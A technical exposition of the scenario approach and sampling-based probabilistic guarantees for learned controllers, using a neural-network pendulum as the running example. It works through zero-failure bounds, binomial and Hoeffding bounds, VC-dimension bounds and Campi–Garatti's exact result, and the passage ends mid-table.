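# The scenario approach and sampling-based guarantees for learned controllers

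## What does a sampling-based guarantee for a controller claim?

The scenario approach is a method from control engineering and optimization for making decisions under uncertainty. An engineer draws a finite number of random cases, designs or checks something on them, then applies a theorem that bounds the probability of failure on a new case from the same source. It dates from the mid-2000s, when researchers in robust control wanted a practical way to handle design problems with infinitely many constraints. Engineers have since applied it to power grids, brake actuators, drug dosing and stock portfolios. It suits neural network controllers because an engineer can check a finished network by running the system many times, without analyzing the network's weights.

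A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a system into commands to it. Each command changes the system, which changes the next measurement and so the next command. The controller and the system together form a closed loop. A small controller error early in a run can feed back and grow, so checking a network's outputs one at a time is not enough to establish whether the loop behaves as intended.

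### A neural network balancing a pendulum

One example is a rod with a weight at the top, a hinge at the bottom and a small motor at the hinge. Twenty times a second, a neural network receives the rod's angle and speed and outputs a torque for the motor. The network has two inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, which makes 81 adjustable numbers. The list of these numbers is called the design, written θ, and its length is d = 81. A run starts with the rod at rest and lasts ten seconds, or 200 commands. The rod must never lean more than 30 degrees from upright during the run.

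The engineer does not know the exact mass of the weight, the friction in the hinge, the starting angle, or the gusts of wind that push the rod at each of the 200 steps. The example is simple but standard. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) used an inverted pendulum under random torque disturbances to compare ways of estimating a failure probability. A competition for tools that verify neural network control systems also includes a single pendulum among its benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

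A scenario, written δ, is one random draw of everything uncertain in a run. Here it consists of 203 numbers: mass, friction, starting angle and 200 gusts. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, defined scenarios the same way for a neural network that steers a towing kite. Their scenario contains the starting state, the controller's initial estimate of that state, and the full sequence of disturbances and measurement noise. The controller and the scenario together determine the entire run, so a simulator can replay it.

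Let f(θ, δ) be the largest lean in the run minus 30 degrees, so that the run passes if f(θ, δ) ≤ 0. If there are several requirements, such as an additional limit on motor current, we can define a similar value for each and let f be the largest of them after suitable scaling.

### Every case, most cases, or the sampled cases

Suppose the engineer wants the network that meets the requirement with the least motor effort. Campi and Calafiore's *Decision making in an uncertain environment* sets out three versions of this problem, which differ only in which cases the requirement must cover.

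| Kind of requirement | Condition on θ | For the pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Robust constraint | f(θ, δ) ≤ 0 for every possible δ | The rod stays within 30 degrees in every possible run |
| Chance constraint | f(θ, δ) ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − ε | The rod stays within 30 degrees in all but a fraction ε of runs |
| Scenario program | f(θ, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for the sampled δ₁ to δ_N | The rod stays within 30 degrees in N particular runs |

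Ideally, the controller would satisfy the robust constraint, but this constraint amounts to infinitely many conditions, and the resulting problem is often computationally intractable. It may also have no solution. The pendulum's motor has limited torque, so if the gusts have no upper limit, some gust will topple the rod whatever the network does. The engineer has to assume a maximum gust strength before the robust problem can have a solution.

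The chance constraint allows a failure probability of at most ε, the risk level the user accepts. This is usually a sensible requirement, but it is hard to work with because finding the failure probability of even one candidate θ means computing an integral over all the uncertain quantities. For the pendulum, that integral has 203 dimensions.

The scenario program has only N conditions, and a computer can check each one by running a simulation. These N runs matter only for what they show about the cases that were not sampled. The scenario approach solves this third problem and then proves something about the second. It cannot solve the first without a further assumption, such as a known limit on how fast f changes between neighbouring cases. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that no finite number of samples can rule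 out violations entirely within this framework.

### Two probabilities, one inside the other

The violation probability of a design is

V(θ) = P{δ : f(θ, δ) > 0},

the probability that a new scenario breaks the requirement. Many papers simply call it the risk. If V(θ) = 0.004, then about four runs in a thousand end with the rod past 30 degrees. The chance constraint is the condition V(θ) ≤ ε. The engineer cannot read V(θ) off the samples, though, and the theory offers a bound on it that holds with high confidence:

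Pᴺ{V(θ) ≤ ε} ≥ 1 − β.

Here P is the probability of a single scenario and Pᴺ is the probability of a batch of N independent scenarios. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the statement means that at most one batch in a million leads to a controller that fails in more than one run in a hundred.

The number ε is an upper bound on the probability that a future run fails, and a lucky draw of samples does not lower this bound. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 runs of the pendulum could include up to about 100 failures without contradicting the guarantee.

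The confidence parameter β bounds the probability of drawing a batch too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. A random batch may contain only light weights and calm air. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) mentions the extreme case of drawing the same constraint N times. No theorem can exclude such a batch, so β must be positive. It can still be tiny, because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. The same paper suggests 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, while *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolbox for scenario programs, gives 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical.

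Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, ran a simulation that shows both levels. The task was to predict the severity of a disease from a cheap test. From 100 simulated patients, they computed the narrowest band of constant width around a straight line that contained all 100. A failure was a new patient outside the band. They repeated this 1,000 times with fresh patients. Because they had chosen the distribution, they could compute V exactly for every band. It varied from batch to batch but never exceeded 11%. Their analysis gives a probability of 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ that V exceeds 11% for a given batch, so the expected number of such batches in 1,000 repetitions is less than one. In the notation above, ε is 0.11 and β is 7.73 × 10⁻⁴.

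β bounds the probability, before the samples are drawn, that the procedure will return a controller whose V(θ) exceeds ε. It is not the probability that a controller already obtained is unsafe, because once the samples are drawn, V(θ) either exceeds ε or does not. An engineer who draws many batches and keeps the one with the best result therefore cannot claim the stated confidence. For the same reason, Karg and colleagues divide β by the number of candidate controllers when they want a guarantee that covers all of them at once.

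The guarantee has the same structure as those in "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Probably" corresponds to 1 − β and "approximately" to ε.

### What the number does not tell

A bound on V(θ) limits the total probability of failure, but not how failures are distributed across pendulums. If V(θ) is exactly 1%, every pendulum, whatever its mass, might fall once in a hundred runs, or the heaviest 1% might fall every time and the others never. Both cases satisfy the same guarantee. Samari and colleagues make the related point that the guarantee allows rare but critical violations, which are unacceptable in some safety-critical applications.

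The guarantee also doesn't account for how severe a failure is. A lean of 31 degrees and a rod flat on the table each count as one failure. This depends partly on how f is defined. Karg and colleagues bound numerical measures of a run, such as its largest constraint violation, instead of using only pass or fail. Even then, the result is that the measure exceeds a given level with probability at most ε, with no bound on how far it exceeds that level. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows how to use the same samples to bound the probability of missing a second, stricter standard that the design never enforced. For the pendulum, that standard could be a lean of at most 15 degrees.

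When there are several requirements, ε may apply to each one separately or to all of them together. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the individual risk of breaking one requirement from the joint risk of breaking at least one. If the rod leans too far in 1% of runs and the motor overheats in 1% of runs, the joint risk is between 1% and 2%, depending on how often both happen in the same run.

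The definition also includes a time limit. The pendulum's guarantee covers ten seconds, so a controller that drifts slowly and lets the rod fall in the eleventh second still meets it.

### Where the randomness comes from

"Probability" here covers two sources of chance, which Samari and colleagues distinguish. The first is the system itself, where random gusts mean that the same pendulum with the same starting angle may stay up in one run and fall in another. The second is the data, because the engineer draws cases at random and a different draw would have led to a different conclusion.

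If the wind is off and the mass and friction are fixed, the pendulum is deterministic, and each starting angle either always passes or always fails. A sampling-based guarantee is still probabilistic. Here ε bounds the share of starting angles that fail, weighted by how often the engineer's distribution produces them, and β is still the probability of a misleading batch. With the wind on and the mass and friction varying again, V(θ) combines in a single number the randomness of the gusts and the spread of starting angles, masses and frictions.

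The meaning of that number therefore depends on what P represents. Campi and colleagues note in their 2009 tutorial that P is sometimes the actual likelihood of each situation and sometimes only the relative importance that the designer attaches to it. In one of their examples, they sample two unknown parameters uniformly from a square, with ε = 0.01. The guarantee then leaves out at most 1% of the square's area. The theorem does not establish that at most 1% of the systems actually built will fall in that area.

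The guarantee also needs the scenarios to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every scenario comes from the same P, and "independent" means that no draw affects another. The 200 gusts within one run may still depend on each other in any way, as real gusts do. But the engineer may not record one pendulum for an hour, cut the recording into 360 ten-second pieces and count them as 360 scenarios, because all the pieces share one mass and one hinge, and each begins where the previous one ended. Samari and colleagues observe that i.i.d. data require a separate, independent run for each sample, which is slow and costly on hardware, and that the approach therefore mainly suits simulators. Campi and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the assumption is limiting and describe some workarounds, such as cutting a long recording only at moments when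 the system starts afresh.

"Distribution-free" means that the bound holds whatever P is. The engineer has to assume that some P exists, but need not know it or estimate it. In a second round of the disease simulation, the same authors replaced the distribution of patients with a quite different one, and V varied across batches in exactly the same way as before. (Such an exact match is special to simple problems like that one; in general only the bound carries over.)

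The bound holds for any distribution that produced the samples, provided future runs come from that same distribution. It no longer applies if, for example, the pendulum is moved to a windier roof. If the scenarios are recordings of real pendulums outdoors, the engineer doesn't need to model the weather. If they come from a simulator, someone had to choose the range of masses and the strength of the gusts, and the guarantee covers only pendulums under those simulated conditions.

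### Testing a finished controller and designing one

So far we have assumed nothing about how the engineer chose θ. The mathematics depends heavily on whether the engineer chose it before or after seeing the samples.

In testing, the engineer draws fresh scenarios to check a finished network. V(θ) is then a fixed, unknown number, and only the test results are random, so β is the probability that a bad network passes. The samples are unbiased evidence because nobody chose the network for its performance on them. Karg and colleagues stress that the number of test runs depends on ε and β, not on the dimension of the problem. A network with 81 million weights therefore needs the same number of test runs as one with 81.

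In design, the engineer chooses θ to pass on the samples, for instance by solving the scenario program. Passing all N cases is then much weaker evidence, because θ was chosen to pass them. A network with enough adjustable parameters might balance all N sampled pendulums by fitting peculiarities of those N, and do badly on the next one. V(θ) also becomes random, because a different batch would have produced a different θ. The required number of samples now depends on how freely the design can be fitted to them, and in the classical results it grows with d.

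The obvious remedy is to set some samples aside and test on those. Campi and Calafiore recommend this as an additional check, because testing involves no optimization and the test batch can therefore be very large. The scenario approach is distinctive in letting an engineer certify a design from the same data that produced it, as Carè and colleagues emphasize. This is valuable when each scenario is a patient or a day of weather, but less so when a simulator can produce another million runs overnight.

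The original theorems rely on convexity, a property of optimization problems under which every local optimum is a global one, to extend the guarantee from sampled cases to unseen ones. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so an engineer who trains the pendulum's network on sampled runs cannot apply those theorems to all 81 weights. The engineer has to test the network on fresh runs or use a later, more general theory.

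## How many random tests does a finished controller need?

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, a finished controller has to pass all of 1,375 random scenarios. The number is the same for a thermostat and an airliner. It comes from a short calculation that robust control researchers took up in the 1990s, after exact analysis turned out to be intractable for many systems.

### From worst cases to random tests

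Robust control seeks controllers that work for every value of the uncertain parameters within stated bounds. Checking this can be very hard even for linear systems. Bai, Tempo and Fu mention two such problems, both NP-hard, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*: computing the structured singular value, a standard measure of how much uncertainty a system tolerates before it becomes unstable, and deciding whether every matrix with entries in given intervals is stable. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Faster approximate methods exist, but they often replace the true set of uncertainties with a larger, simpler one, so they can reject a controller that works.

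In the early 1990s, Stengel and Ray instead drew the parameters at random and counted how often the system failed. According to Chen and Zhou (1998), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, this approach attracted new interest once NP-hardness had become a central concern. In 1996 Khargonekar and Tikku showed that randomized analysis takes only polynomial time. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived explicit sample sizes that are much smaller than the classical ones and that an engineer can compute before the first run. Vidyasagar applied statistical learning theory to the harder problem of designing a controller from samples.

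### When every run passes

Suppose that the pendulum's network is bad, meaning V(θ) > ε. Each run then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent runs all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. The engineer wants this probability to be at most β. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound:

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.816/0.01005, or 1,375 runs after rounding up. Raising the confidence by making β ten times smaller adds only about 229 runs, but making ε ten times smaller raises the total about tenfold, to 13,809.

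The formula does not depend on the dimension of the system's state, the size of the network, or the number of random values in each scenario (203 here), because the proof uses only whether each run passes or fails. Running the tests is in effect tossing a coin of unknown bias.

The same number of runs also bounds a measure of performance. Suppose the largest lean in the 1,375 runs is 22 degrees. With the same confidence, at most 1% of future runs will lean further than that, even though the engineer did not choose 22 degrees in advance. The bound fails only if all N runs miss the worst 1% of possible runs, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Chen and Zhou proved that the bound still holds when many scenarios give exactly the same value of f, a case that the simplest version of this argument does not cover.

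Bai and colleagues gave an example with four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. The system loses stability when the first parameter reaches 0.01, so a worst-case guarantee cannot extend past a box of half-width 0.01. They drew 4,603 random points from the full box, enough for ε = 0.001 and β = 0.01, and the system was stable at every one. This gives 99% confidence that the system is unstable in at most 0.1% of the full box, which has 6.25 million times the volume of the small one. But the samples missed the unstable points that the full box does contain, and at the worst sampled point the system was stable by a margin of only about 0.000004.

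The sampled maximum can thus be a poor estimate of the true maximum. A random point lands near the worst case only if it is close in every coordinate. If "near" means within a tenth of each parameter's range, a uniform draw succeeds with probability of about one in 10,000 for four parameters, and one in 10²⁰³ for the pendulum's 203 if all of them were uniform and mattered equally. Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, found that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension even when the function is linear and the set is a ball or a cube. The zero-failure bound avoids this growth because it limits only the share of scenarios worse than the sampled maximum.

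### When some runs fail

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good controllers. If the pendulum's network fails in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, it completes 1,375 runs without a failure about once in a thousand attempts. Even a network that fails in 0.1% of runs passes only a quarter of the time.

An engineer can instead estimate V(θ) from the observed fraction of failures. Hoeffding's inequality, often called the Chernoff bound in this literature, limits the probability that this fraction differs from V(θ) by more than ε to 2exp(−2Nε²). Setting that expression to at most β gives

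N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

For the same two numbers, Hoeffding's bound requires 72,544 runs, about 53 times as many as before, because ε now has a different meaning. In the zero-failure bound, ε is the risk level, and the test only has to catch controllers that fail more often than that. In Hoeffding's bound, ε is the allowed error of an estimate, which must be within one percentage point of V(θ) whatever V(θ) is, including near 50%, where the observed fraction fluctuates most. Random error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

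Hoeffding's bound is loose when failures are rare. If 72 of the 72,544 runs fail, or about 0.1%, Hoeffding's bound implies that V(θ) is below 1.1%. The binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each number of failures, implies with the same confidence that V(θ) is below about 0.17%.

The binomial distribution also leads to a test that tolerates up to k failures. A controller with V(θ) > ε passes it with probability of at most β if

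Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. For k = 0 the sum is just (1 − ε)ᴺ. For k = 1, solving the inequality numerically gives 1,661 runs instead of 1,375. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, derived a formula that avoids the numerical work at the price of some extra runs:

N ≥ (1/ε) [k + ln(1/β) + √(2k ln(1/β))].

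It gives 2,008 runs if one failure is allowed and 4,044 if ten are. With ten allowed, the network that fails in 0.1% of runs passes more than 99% of the time. The engineer has to choose k and N before testing, because switching to the more lenient test after seeing a failure in run 900, for example, gives a bad controller a second chance to pass.

### Is the sampling distribution arbitrary?

These bounds hold for every distribution P, but V(θ) depends on P. Bai and colleagues show that the failure probability is zero if P gives no weight to the parameter values that cause failure, and one if P gives them all the weight. This dependence was the main objection from worst-case researchers, who usually start with bounds on a parameter and no statistics about it. Lagoa and Barmish (2002) took up the objection in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*. In their example of a mass on a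 spring with uncertain stiffness and damping, the average response to a slow push is 2.31 under a uniform distribution and 2.00 under a narrow bell curve.

One reply was to look for a distribution that is safe to use when the true one is unknown. Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, assumed that the parameters vary independently, that deviations above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and that large deviations are no more likely than small ones. Many manufacturing processes roughly fit this description. If the set of acceptable values is also convex and symmetric about the nominal point, the uniform distribution gives the lowest probability of success in the class, because it puts as much weight on large deviations as the assumptions allow. A test with uniform samples is therefore conservative for every distribution in the class.

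Lagoa and Barmish applied this result to a system with 12 uncertain coefficients. Classical theory guarantees stability for deviations up to 0.021. They allowed deviations up to 0.03, about 40% more, and estimated that the system remains stable with probability at least 0.9969 under any distribution in the class. They picture the bad set in such problems as a few thin icicles reaching into the box. A worst-case guarantee extends only to the tip of the longest icicle, no matter how little of the box the icicles fill.

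The reply is weaker when the acceptable set isn't convex and symmetric, and Bai and colleagues observe that it generally isn't. The worst distribution in the class is then uniform over some smaller box around the nominal point. For an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors, Lagoa and Barmish estimated a success probability of 0.69 with uniform sampling over the full range and 0.486 with the worst smaller box, so sampling the full range overestimated the worst-case probability. They found the worst box by searching over a grid, which becomes impractical with many parameters. There is no particular reason to expect the acceptable set for a neural network controller to be convex and symmetric, so the 1997 theorem offers little reassurance there.

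Bai and colleagues defended the uniform distribution for a different reason. Among distributions with smooth densities, it requires the fewest samples to locate the maximum of every function whose slope stays below a known limit. The required sample size still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the result is unrelated to how often each parameter value occurs in practice.

The dispute continued after the mathematics had matured. In *Probability in Control?*, Willems replied to a 2010 defence of randomization by Marco Campi, a founder of the scenario approach. Willems argued that robust stability by definition means stability for all values of the uncertain parameters, so randomization has little to offer there. He also found it hard to imagine a convincing case in which a designer knows the relative frequencies of different plants (the systems under control) but can't measure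 the one at hand. A fleet of vehicles comes close to such a case. In *A Sequential Learning Algorithm for Probabilistically Robust Controller Tuning* (2021), Chin, Manzie and colleagues tuned one diesel engine controller for a fleet whose engines differ. Willems also asked where the numerical probabilities come from, a question that still needs an answer in each application.

Supporters of random testing also pointed out that worst-case guarantees rest on their own assumption about the bounds of the uncertainty. In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) compared two controllers for a simple system with two uncertain parameters. Controller A stabilizes the system everywhere in a chosen box, while controller B fails in about 0.02% of the box's area. They then let the parameters follow bell curves, which fall inside the box 91% of the time. Controller A went unstable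 with probability 2.3%, 112 times the probability for B, because A performs badly just outside the box. The example shows that a controller guaranteed to work for every case in a box can have a higher overall risk than one without that guarantee. It doesn't establish that designs with an accepted risk are usually safer, because Chen, Aravena and Zhou chose both the bell curves and the controllers.

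One remedy is to report a curve instead of a single number. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006) plots the share of parameter values that pass against the size of the box, which shows how quickly a controller deteriorates beyond its guaranteed range. It reuses samples from larger boxes in smaller ones, so the average amount of computation stays bounded however fine the plot is. Many engineers now use both worst-case and sampling methods. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-ROMULOC* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2018) calls the former pessimistic and the latter optimistic, and presents a toolbox that applies both to the same model of a satellite.

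### Choosing among several controllers

So far the engineer has tested one controller. Suppose instead that there are m candidates, all fixed in advance, and that the engineer runs them on the same N scenarios and keeps one that passes every time. Each bad candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most m(1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep the sum below β, the engineer replaces β by β/m in the zero-failure bound:

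N ≥ ln(m/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The required number of runs rises from 1,375 to 1,833 with 100 candidates, and to only 2,750 with a million. The guarantee covers every candidate that passes, so the engineer may choose among them by any criterion, such as least motor effort.

The number of runs depends on m only through its logarithm, so the family can be enormous. If each of the pendulum network's 81 weights may take ten values, there are 10⁸¹ possible networks, and 19,933 runs suffice for all of them. A training algorithm can search among them by any method, without trying them all, and the network it returns has the guarantee if it passes every run. The number of runs now depends on the number of weights, because ln m grows in proportion to it.

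An engineer who repairs a controller after each failed test and tries again also gets several chances to pass by luck. Alamo and colleagues handle this by drawing fresh scenarios for every attempt and dividing β among the attempts, so that the shares never add up to more than β. If the shares shrink with the square of the attempt number, the tenth attempt needs 1,883 runs without a failure. They also show when a zero-failure rule is a bad choice. In one example, every possible design fails at least 7.4% of the time and the permitted rate is 10%. Under that rule, the probability that a million attempts would produce no accepted design is above 98%.

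If the weights can take any real value, m is infinite and β/m is zero. Statistical learning theory avoids this problem by counting the patterns of passes and failures that the controllers can produce on N scenarios, which are finite in number even for an infinite family. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, h, is the largest number of scenarios on which the family can produce every possible pattern. For N larger than h, the number of patterns is at most (eN/h)ʰ, which grows much more slowly than 2ᴺ. This made learning theory, which does not require convexity, the natural first tool for designing controllers from samples.

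The sample sizes were large, however. A standard version of the argument compares the N scenarios with an imaginary second batch of the same size and requires

2(2eN/h)ʰ 2^(−εN/2) ≤ β.

For h = 81, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, N is about 230,000. Part of this number comes from the comparison, since 2^(−εN/2) decays at only about a third of the exponential rate of (1 − ε)ᴺ. The rest comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for every controller in the family at once, under every possible distribution. The VC dimension of a network in a closed loop may also be far larger than its number of weights, and it is hard to compute. Later researchers reduced these numbers, but Alamo and colleagues still describe explicit bounds of this kind as potentially overly conservative. For convex problems, the scenario theorem needs far fewer samples because it covers only the optimal design, not every design that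 passes.

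## How many samples does a controller designed from them need?

The zero-failure bound does not apply to a design that solves the scenario program, because such a design passes all N sampled runs however large V(θ) is. With ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, a finished controller must pass 270 runs without a failure. If the engineer instead uses 270 runs to choose ten design variables, the probability that V(θ) exceeds 5% can be 13% rather than 10⁻⁶, even when the design problem is convex.

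Learning theory avoids the error, but often requires many samples. Calafiore and Dabbene, in *Average and Worst-Case Techniques in Convex Optimization with Stochastic Uncertainty*, fit three unknowns to four linear equations with uncertain coefficients. The learning-theory bound requires 3,115,043 samples to minimize the average squared error, although their algorithm settled down within 100,000. An early scenario bound requires 386 samples to minimize the largest error. These are different problems, so the ratio of the two bounds overstates the difference between the methods.

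### The convex scenario program

Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied the following problem:

minimize cᵀθ over θ in Θ, subject to f(θ, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

Here θ is a list of d numbers, cᵀθ is a weighted sum of them, and Θ is a closed convex set defined by any limits that apply in every scenario. The linear objective is not a real restriction. To minimize the worst sampled cost, for example, the engineer adds a variable h, requires the cost to stay below h in every sampled scenario, and minimizes h. This increases d by one.

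The main assumption is that f is convex in θ for each fixed δ, so if two designs meet the requirement in a given scenario, every weighted average of them does too. The function f can depend on δ in any way, and δ can have any number of components. The theory also assumes that the scenarios are i.i.d. and that the program has exactly one solution. If several designs tie for the optimum, a fixed rule, such as choosing the one with the smallest norm, makes the solution unique.

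### Why at most d samples determine the solution

A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. If a convex program with d variables has a solution, it has at most d support constraints, regardless of the number of samples N.

With two variables, each design is a point on a plane. Suppose the objective is to find the lowest point allowed. Each sampled scenario rules out part of the plane and leaves a convex region, and the solution is the lowest point that all the regions share. Typically it sits at the bottom of a V, where the edges of two regions meet, one coming down from the left and the other from the right. Removing either of the two scenarios that form the V lowers the solution, but removing any other scenario doesn't change it.

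In two dimensions, there cannot be three support constraints. If A, B and C were all support constraints, removing A would give a lower solution a that satisfies every constraint except A, and removing B or C would give similar points b and c. We can draw a horizontal line just below the original solution and move a, b and c straight towards that solution until each reaches the line. The original solution satisfies every constraint, so by convexity each moved point still satisfies the constraints it satisfied before. One of the three points on the line, say b, lies between the other two. Since a and c both satisfy B, by convexity b now does too, so it satisfies every constraint. But b is lower than the original solution, which contradicts that solution being optimal. Calafiore and Campi prove the general case by repeating this argument one dimension at a time.

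A program can also have fewer than d support constraints. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, compare two ways of enclosing random points on a plane, each with three design variables. With probability one, the strip of smallest vertical width is determined by exactly three points. The smallest circle may be determined by three points, or by two at opposite ends of a diameter. They call a problem fully supported if it has exactly d support constraints with probability one, as the strip problem does.

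### The average violation probability

The limit on support constraints leads to a bound on the mean of V(θ). Suppose the engineer draws N + 1 scenarios, sets one aside and solves the program with the other N. If the solution violates the omitted constraint, then adding that constraint changes the solution, so it is a support constraint of the enlarged problem, which has at most d of them.

All N + 1 scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the omitted one. The probability that the omitted scenario violates the solution is thus at most d/(N + 1). This probability is also the mean of V(θ) over all possible batches, which gives

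E[V(θ)] ≤ d/(N + 1).

With ten variables and 643 samples, for example, the mean is at most 1.6%. The argument relies on exchangeability, which means that the order of the scenarios carries no information. Conformal prediction relies on the same property.

Calafiore and Campi first used Markov's inequality to turn the bound on the mean of V(θ) into a bound on how often V(θ) exceeds ε. By this inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. The resulting condition, N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, requires many samples when β is small because N grows in proportion to 1/β. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, it requires 199,999,999 samples.

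Their own examples therefore used values of β such as 0.1 and 0.01. One example fitted a curve to three points with uncertain positions. The problem had four variables and needed 399 samples with ε = β = 0.1. The worst error over the samples was about 40% lower than the bound from a method that covers every case. A test on a million fresh samples estimated V(θ) at about 0.4%, far below the permitted 10%.

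### From the mean to the whole distribution

Later the same year, Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *A new bound on the generalization rate of sampled convex programs*, made the dependence on 1/β logarithmic. Their argument resembles the one for m candidate controllers. Some group of d samples would by itself have produced the final design, and there are C(N, d) groups of that size. Each group yields one candidate, which can be the final design only if it satisfies the other N − d sampled constraints. Those constraints played no part in choosing it, so a candidate with V(θ) > ε satisfies them all with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Adding over the groups gives

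Pᴺ{V(θ) > ε} ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ.

For the same three numbers, this requires about 1,400 samples instead of 200 million. It is still too pessimistic, because it treats every bad candidate as if its violation probability were only just above ε, even though much worse candidates are much less likely to pass.

In 2008, Campi and Garatti worked out exactly how V(θ) is distributed. Their theorem is

Pᴺ{V(θ) > ε} ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ,

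with equality for every fully supported problem. No better bound can hold for all convex problems with d variables. The figure of 7.73 × 10⁻⁴ in the disease example comes from this sum, with N = 100, d = 3 and ε = 0.11.

The proof starts with a fully supported problem. Let F(v) be the probability that a design computed from just d scenarios has a violation probability of at most v. Now draw N scenarios. Each group of d is equally likely to be the group of support constraints, so any particular group has probability 1/C(N, d). It is the supporting group exactly when its design satisfies the remaining N − d constraints. If that design has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. Averaging over v gives

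∫₀¹ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ dF(v) = 1/C(N, d) for every N ≥ d.

These equations determine all the moments of the distribution, and F(v) = vᵈ is the only distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with those moments. This distribution depends on the problem only through d.

To find the probability that V(θ) exceeds ε, Campi and Garatti add up the contributions of all the groups, counting only values of v above ε:

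C(N, d) ∫ (1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ · d · vᵈ⁻¹ dv, from v = ε to v = 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the binomial sum. The integrand, multiplied by C(N, d), is the density of the Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. Its mean is d/(N + 1), so the earlier bound on the mean is also exact for fully supported problems.

If a problem has fewer than d support constraints, Campi and Garatti replace the solution with a ball centred on it and enlarge the ball until it touches d constraints. A new scenario that excludes the centre also excludes part of the ball, so a bound for the ball also holds for the solution. Some problems are still degenerate, for example because several sampled constraints coincide. For these problems, Campi and Garatti shift each constraint by a small random amount and let the shifts shrink to zero.

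The same sum appeared in the test that allows a finished controller up to k failures, with k = d − 1, so designing a controller with d variables takes as many samples as that test. For d = 1, this is the zero-failure test. Choosing the smallest limit that covers all the pendulum runs is a scenario program with one variable, which is why the largest lean in 1,375 runs was a valid limit for future runs.

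### What makes the number of samples large

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, solving the inequality numerically gives N = 643. Campi and colleagues also give a formula that is sufficient and needs no numerical search:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

Here it gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 after rounding up, about half as many again as the exact sum requires.

The number of samples depends only weakly on β. With ε = 0.05 and ten design variables, making β a million times smaller, 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶, raises the exact number from 643 to 985. The number is more sensitive to the risk level and the number of design variables. With β = 10⁻⁶, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.005 raises it from 643 to about 6,530, and using 20 design variables instead of ten raises it to 962. In a fully supported problem, the mean of V(θ) is d/(N + 1), which is above ε until N reaches about d/ε, so no reasonable choice of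 β can bring N much below d/ε.

The sample sizes are still far smaller than those from learning theory. For a convex problem with 81 variables, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 18,964 samples, while the learning-theory bound with VC dimension 81 requires about 230,000. Calafiore and Campi add that the VC dimension can be infinite even with few design variables. The learning-theory bound is then useless, but the scenario theorem still applies. However, the theorem's guarantee covers only the optimal design, not other designs that satisfy the same samples.

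*Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) extended the theory to problems in which the sampled constraints may contradict each other, so that some batches have no solution. The bound depends on Helly's dimension, ζ, the smallest integer that the number of support constraints exceeds with probability zero. ζ is at most d if every batch has a feasible design, but it can be d + 1 if some batches have none, in which case the sum has to run up to i = d.

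Campi and Garatti had remarked that their bound also holds without the extra term when a solution doesn't always exist. Calafiore's counterexample has one variable, x, and two equally likely constraints: x ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x ≤ −1. Two samples lead to a solution only if they are the same, which happens half the time. That solution always violates the other constraint, so V is 0.5. The probability of getting a solution with V above 0.4 is therefore 0.5, but the sum for d = 1 gives only 0.36. Campi and Garatti's remark mentions solutions that drift off to infinity, while the counterexample uses contradictory constraints, so the two papers may partly concern different cases.

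The table gives the number of samples that each result requires for d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶.

| Result | Condition | N |
|---|---|---|
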